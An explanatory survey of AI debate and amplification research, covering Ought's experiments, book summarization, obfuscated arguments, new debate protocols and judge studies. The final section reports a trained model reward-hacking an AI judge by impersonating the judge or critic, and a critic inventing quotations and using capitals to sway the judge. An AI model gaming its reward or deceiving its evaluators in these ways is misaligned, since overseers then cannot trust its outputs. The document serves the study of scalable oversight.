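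Each judge saw only part of the review. Some saw the main claim and the smaller claims beneath it, while others saw one smaller claim and its quotations. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted the main claim only if every step passed. The test combined amplification's division of labour with debate's opposing arguments, but no AI took part.

Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the full two-level arguments, Ought's method classified 34 of 49 claims (69 percent) correctly. It accepted 11 claims, of which 10 were true, but it rejected 14 true ones.

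These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Ought chose the rule for combining judgments after seeing the results. With two other rules, accuracy was 59 and 55 percent. Judges disagreed widely about the same steps. The results also don't show whether two-level arguments work better than one-level arguments, as they would need to for further splitting to help in amplification.

Some errors came from the splitting itself. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", but meant immature adults. Clues to their age were scattered through the review, so the second expert couldn't refute the claim with one short quotation. In another review, a long paragraph made it clear that the critic liked the film, although no single sentence did.

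In its later guide, *Factored Cognition*, Ought gave a different reason to split tasks up. It contrasted systems trained only on their final results with systems that follow steps people can understand and supervise. For people to supervise the steps, the steps have to remain visible when the system is in use, but in OpenAI's version of amplification X learns to skip them.

### Summarizing whole books

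Christiano and Amodei said in 2018 that they planned to replace the hand-coded program with people. OpenAI later used people in a much larger project, in which Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3 to summarize novels. Their paper, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), describes the method as a form of iterated amplification with a fixed way of splitting the task.

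A simple program cut each book into sections. The model summarized every section, then summarized groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the whole book. People trained the model by writing example summaries and by choosing the better of two summaries it had written. Someone judging a higher-level summary read only the summaries it was based on. Reading the whole book instead would have made each piece of feedback cost more than fifty times as much.

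Wu and colleagues tested the model on the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the website Goodreads, none of which it had been trained on. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's. Just over 5 percent of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, about the average score for human summaries, and over 15 percent scored 5. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones, and many read like lists of events.

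Summaries of whole books scored lower than those for any single stage because mistakes accumulated. The feedback couldn't correct this because people judged each summary against the text it summarized, so a faithful summary of a mistaken summary would get a good rating. Training on every level worked no better than training on the first group of sections and the summary that combined them.

Other mistakes happened because the model saw too little of the book at once. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a woman's hand, and the model reported a marriage proposal because it hadn't seen the part of the chapter that makes it clear he wants to dance. Wu and colleagues also worried about mysteries, where an early detail becomes important only at the end, and about resentment that builds through hints too small to appear in any chapter summary. They thought a model that learned how to split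 up a book might avoid some of these errors, but not all.

The project left out a central part of amplification, because OpenAI never trained a model to summarize a whole book directly. GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, or roughly 1,500 words, so it couldn't read a whole novel at once. Keeping the intermediate summaries let readers trace a doubtful statement back to the passage it came from. Current models can, but a person who wants to check their summary of a novel still has to read the book or rely on help.

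In *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), OpenAI called this "the first large-scale empirical work on scaling alignment techniques". It described its general approach as using models to help people evaluate other models, which is broader than amplification. Wu and colleagues noted that their method could also count as recursive reward modeling, a related proposal by Leike and colleagues in which AI assistants help people judge work on increasingly hard tasks. OpenAI's August 2022 plan for alignment research named recursive reward modeling, debate and iterated amplification together.

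## What later theory and experiments found about debate

In 2019 OpenAI tested debate with people in place of the AIs. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, compares an AI trained on human approval to a physicist whose pay depends on how good an answer looks to a layperson. If the rules of a debate could reward the physicist for being right, similar rules might work for training AI.

Two people who understood a physics problem argued in front of a judge who didn't. One honestly defended the correct answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The problems came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short questions that need little mathematics but are easy to get wrong. For example, when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts, the water level stays the same. The researchers wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90 percent of the time within ten minutes.

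Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even when smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debaters were too good at changing the subject. In a debate about melting ice, one of them pretended not to understand an awkward question and asked a new one instead.

Barnes and colleagues then had the debaters divide their arguments into short claims and choose one to argue about in the next round. The judge decided the whole debate on the last, narrow dispute. But it is hard to define an unfamiliar concept in 250 characters, so a dishonest debater could later claim to have meant whatever was convenient. The researchers therefore added cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from the moment of the original statement. The copy doesn't know what was said later, so it can't adjust its answer. Human debaters can't be copied, so a teammate who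 had seen only the earlier part of the debate could stand in. Cross-examination helped in practice, and in theory it extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems with exponentially long proofs.

### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that, even after all these changes, a dishonest debater can often construct an obfuscated argument, which contains an error that neither side can find. As far as they could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had been studying.

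They illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers made by multiplying two large primes. A quick test shows the number isn't prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. Suppose Alice claims RSA-2048 is prime. She picks a dividing point and says the number has no factor below that point and none above it. Bob knows she must be wrong about one side, but not which.

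In the debate about counting primes, Bob could always challenge the half with the false count because he knew the true counts. Here he has to guess, and Alice can split the range again after each guess. If he guesses wrong once, Alice is defending a true claim, and she wins. His chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is about one in a million.

An honest debater who can't find the flaw in an obfuscated argument could say that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a liar could say the same about a long honest argument. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument whose steps nearly always look right when checked, and an opponent who can't say where the error is. Long honest arguments lose if the judge sides with the objector, and obfuscated arguments win if the judge doesn't.

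Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate, because Bob could explain that factoring is hard and that Alice's argument is therefore suspicious. Their physics examples were harder to tell apart from honest arguments. To construct a dishonest argument of this kind, a debater repeatedly chooses a relevant subclaim that has about a 50 percent chance of being true even if the main answer is wrong. Honest arguments could be just as unwieldy. One already had about thirty claims when the researchers had written out less than half of it, and the largest disagreement at its final steps was over whether something was almost certain or 96 percent likely, which a layperson can't settle.

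The PSPACE theorem still holds, since it assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. For debaters with limited power, Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for the debaters to search for errors, or if it fails only when it contains many errors. This shrinks the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to MA, which is roughly NP with a checker that can use random numbers. They thought many important decisions couldn't be justified in either way. For example, an experienced physicist may be rightly confident of an answer because similar problems have worked out that way before, but be unable to prove it to a layperson step by step. Amplification has a similar weakness, because a person may split a question into subquestions that the model can't answer.

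### New rules for debate

Theorists responded by designing debates for AIs with limited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proposed a method in which the debaters do a feasible amount of work and the judge does much less. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, describe the version for procedures that involve chance:

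1. Alice claims that a procedure, which may rely on human judgments, gives the answer "yes" at least two thirds of the time.
2. At each step, she states the probability of one of two outcomes.
3. Alice and Bob each supply a random number, and the two numbers together determine the outcome.
4. Bob can stop the debate at any step and dispute Alice's probability. The judge then samples that step many times and decides who is right.

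This solves the problem of the thousand coin tosses that Irving and colleagues left open in 2018. Alice can't describe a run of a thousand heads, because she no longer controls the tosses alone. But Holland and colleagues showed that she can still shift her probabilities slightly without losing, and over many rounds these shifts can give the judge a good deal of information about something unrelated to the question.

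The method also requires Alice to go through the whole procedure in steps that a person could judge. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, these steps may be far too long for an AI to write out, even when the AI's own reasoning is short. In that case, the debaters have to split the question and explore only part of it, which brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments.

In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate to deal with this. One AI, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each, so it no longer has to know which subclaim is false. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method works only if the split is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims don't change the main answer. The method also guarantees honesty only on average over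 many questions, and the estimator's best reply may depend in complicated ways on how the prover lies.

In October 2026, Li and colleagues found a simpler method that covers the same problems without those two weaknesses. Suppose Alice says that most of the 99 published papers on a topic support a statistical assumption. If she claims that 66 do, but fewer than half actually do, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one-in-four chance of catching her.

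If Alice claims only 50 supporting papers, a single false one could overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check them all. The new rules let him object that her claim is too sensitive to small errors, and she loses if he can show this.

Checking whether a paper supports the assumption may require another split, and each split reduces Bob's chance of finding the lie. After three splits like the one with 66 papers, his chance is about 1 in 64. Repeating the debate 300 times would still catch Alice with 99 percent probability, whereas checking everything would mean looking at 99³ claims, or nearly a million.

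The same rule excludes some honest arguments. A correct thousand-step proof that depends on every step is as sensitive as an argument can be. Li and colleagues proved that no method can do fundamentally better on these problems if it treats human judgment as a black box, using people's answers without any information about how they reached them. Earlier theoretical work on debate also treated human judgment this way.

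### Objections to relying on two competing AIs

Chen, Kalai and Xi objected in *How to Avoid Debate* (July 2026) that debate needs two equally able AIs, one of which is truthful. A weaker AI may miss its opponent's lies, and if neither AI has a reason to be honest, the judge can't rely on either.

Their alternative uses one AI and random checks. Suppose an AI has written a long legal contract, and whether it is acceptable depends on thousands of human judgments about individual passages. The AI commits to an answer for each judgment, and the judge then asks a person about a small random sample of them. If errors in 1 percent of the judgments would not change the overall result, a false result must involve errors in more than 1 percent. In one version of the method, the judge needs to check only on the order of a hundred judgments to find an error, however long the contract is.

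The single-AI method has much the same limitation as the new debate methods. If one wrong judgment can change the result, the judge may have to check every judgment. Chen and colleagues suggested making tasks more robust by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. Li and colleagues pointed out that the single-AI method needs a procedure fixed at the start, while debaters can decide how to split a question as they go.

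Irving and colleagues acknowledged that training might not lead to perfect play. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) studied debaters who have to learn what the judge will accept. In some cases, competing debaters could never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters could learn them after only a fixed number of mistakes. Errors by the judge were also unusually harmful. For some problems that take *d* mistakes to learn from a perfect judge, *k* wrong verdicts can raise the number to the order of *d* times *k*. In ordinary learning from labels, each wrong label adds only about one mistake in the long run.

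### Debates with human and AI judges

The early experiments used questions about long reading passages. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. In 2022, debates of one or two turns did not make human judges more accurate. In 2023 and 2024, longer debates helped judges who couldn't see the passage when the debaters could. Some of this benefit may have come simply from the debaters quoting the passage. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, results were mixed.

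Most of these studies compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues to the judge for one answer, right or wrong. Carro and colleagues made the same comparison in October 2026, with 507 people in five experiments. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life". For each debate they wrote one true and one false statement, and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated them, each arguing for one in three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general subject.

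In the basic debate experiment, judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. This gain was statistically significant, but the judges had started below the 50 percent expected from guessing and finished not far above it. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. Combining several people's verdicts after a debate, with more weight for confident judges, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Letting people discuss a debate before deciding brought no improvement.

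Weaker AI models gained less from judging the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though the drop wasn't statistically significant. These models already knew many of the answers, so they had less room to improve than the human judges. Carro and colleagues therefore also told models to start with true or false beliefs. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4 was slightly more accurate if it started with true beliefs and less accurate if it started with false ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected some of its false beliefs, but its accuracy in those cases rose only from 3.5 to 20.2 percent.

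Bad arguments can sway people too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 369 people judged AI debates about detective stories. When one side used tactics such as jargon, extra length or logical fallacies, verdicts moved towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it accused the real culprit. The study used only debates in which the tactic had swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect might be smaller in debates not selected this way.

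Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offered an explanation for the mixed results with AI judges. In their version of debate, one AI solves a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic says whether the solution is right. They tried five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge. For three pairs, debate beat consultancy by 7 to 16 points on a score that equally weights recognizing correct and incorrect solutions. For the other two, it made no difference.

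The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairs without a benefit, the critic was no better than the judge. The judge also checked the solution much less often once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarize the criticism instead. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added no measurable benefit. Because they had only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues called their explanation a hypothesis. In a later summary, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, they reported that the three successful pairs also improved on mathematics.

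### Training a model through debate

The experiments above tested whether debate improves verdicts. OpenAI had also proposed training AIs on the judge's verdicts, which rewards them for exploiting the judge's mistakes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of training at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI judge supplies the reward.

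In one experiment, researchers trained a model of about the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they kept unchanged. The judge alone solved about 67 percent of the problems. The trained model started slightly below that score but soon surpassed it.

In debate training, the model played both sides. As Alice, it solved a problem. As Bob, it read her solution and wrote a critique. The judge then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. For comparison, the researchers trained the model without Bob, and also trained one with the true answers as its reward. They used the true answers in the other runs only to measure accuracy, which peaked on new problems as follows:

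| Training | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge sees only Alice's solution | 72.6% |
| Judge also sees Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| True answers supply the reward | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with true answers. That is a gain of only about two percentage points, and the result with true answers comes from a single run. Kenton and colleagues considered it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak with debate. Without Bob, Alice's rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to add comments in which she pretended to be the judge or Bob, and by 30 percent of the way through training she did this about 90 percent of the time. Developers without an answer key couldn't tell when to stop such a run.

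The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer with debate. Slower learning might explain some of the difference, since the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep debate training stable and used only half of each batch to train Alice's solutions. But Bob's critiques clearly helped when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The judge then stayed accurate longest when Alice could reply to Bob's critique, for less time when she couldn't, and for the least time without Bob.

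Alice's answers improved even though Bob often argued badly. He pointed out real gaps, but he also quibbled over wording and invented quotations when the judge was the weakened one. Instructing him to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because attacking earned him more reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about the experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compared Bob to a defence attorney who makes the strongest case regardless of the truth. They accepted that he might lie, because only Alice's first answer would be used after training. They were less happy that he relied on bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge reject a "catastrophic" error.

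The method worked only because the researchers limited Bob's critiques to between 50 and 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. A limit prevents this but may also stop Bob from explaining a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues expect debaters to learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

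A concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) had a less encouraging result. They also trained a model on mathematics with a weaker AI judge, and its solutions became more accurate. But the critic learned to win with baseless objections, so reward hacking got worse during training. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference to the problems. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of the problems it was given, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why the researchers handicapped it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens, or several hundred words. In the DeepMind experiment, the model still had to learn both to solve the problems and to criticize solutions. This may explain part of the difference, but the DeepMind critic also dominated the debates until the researchers limited how much it could write.
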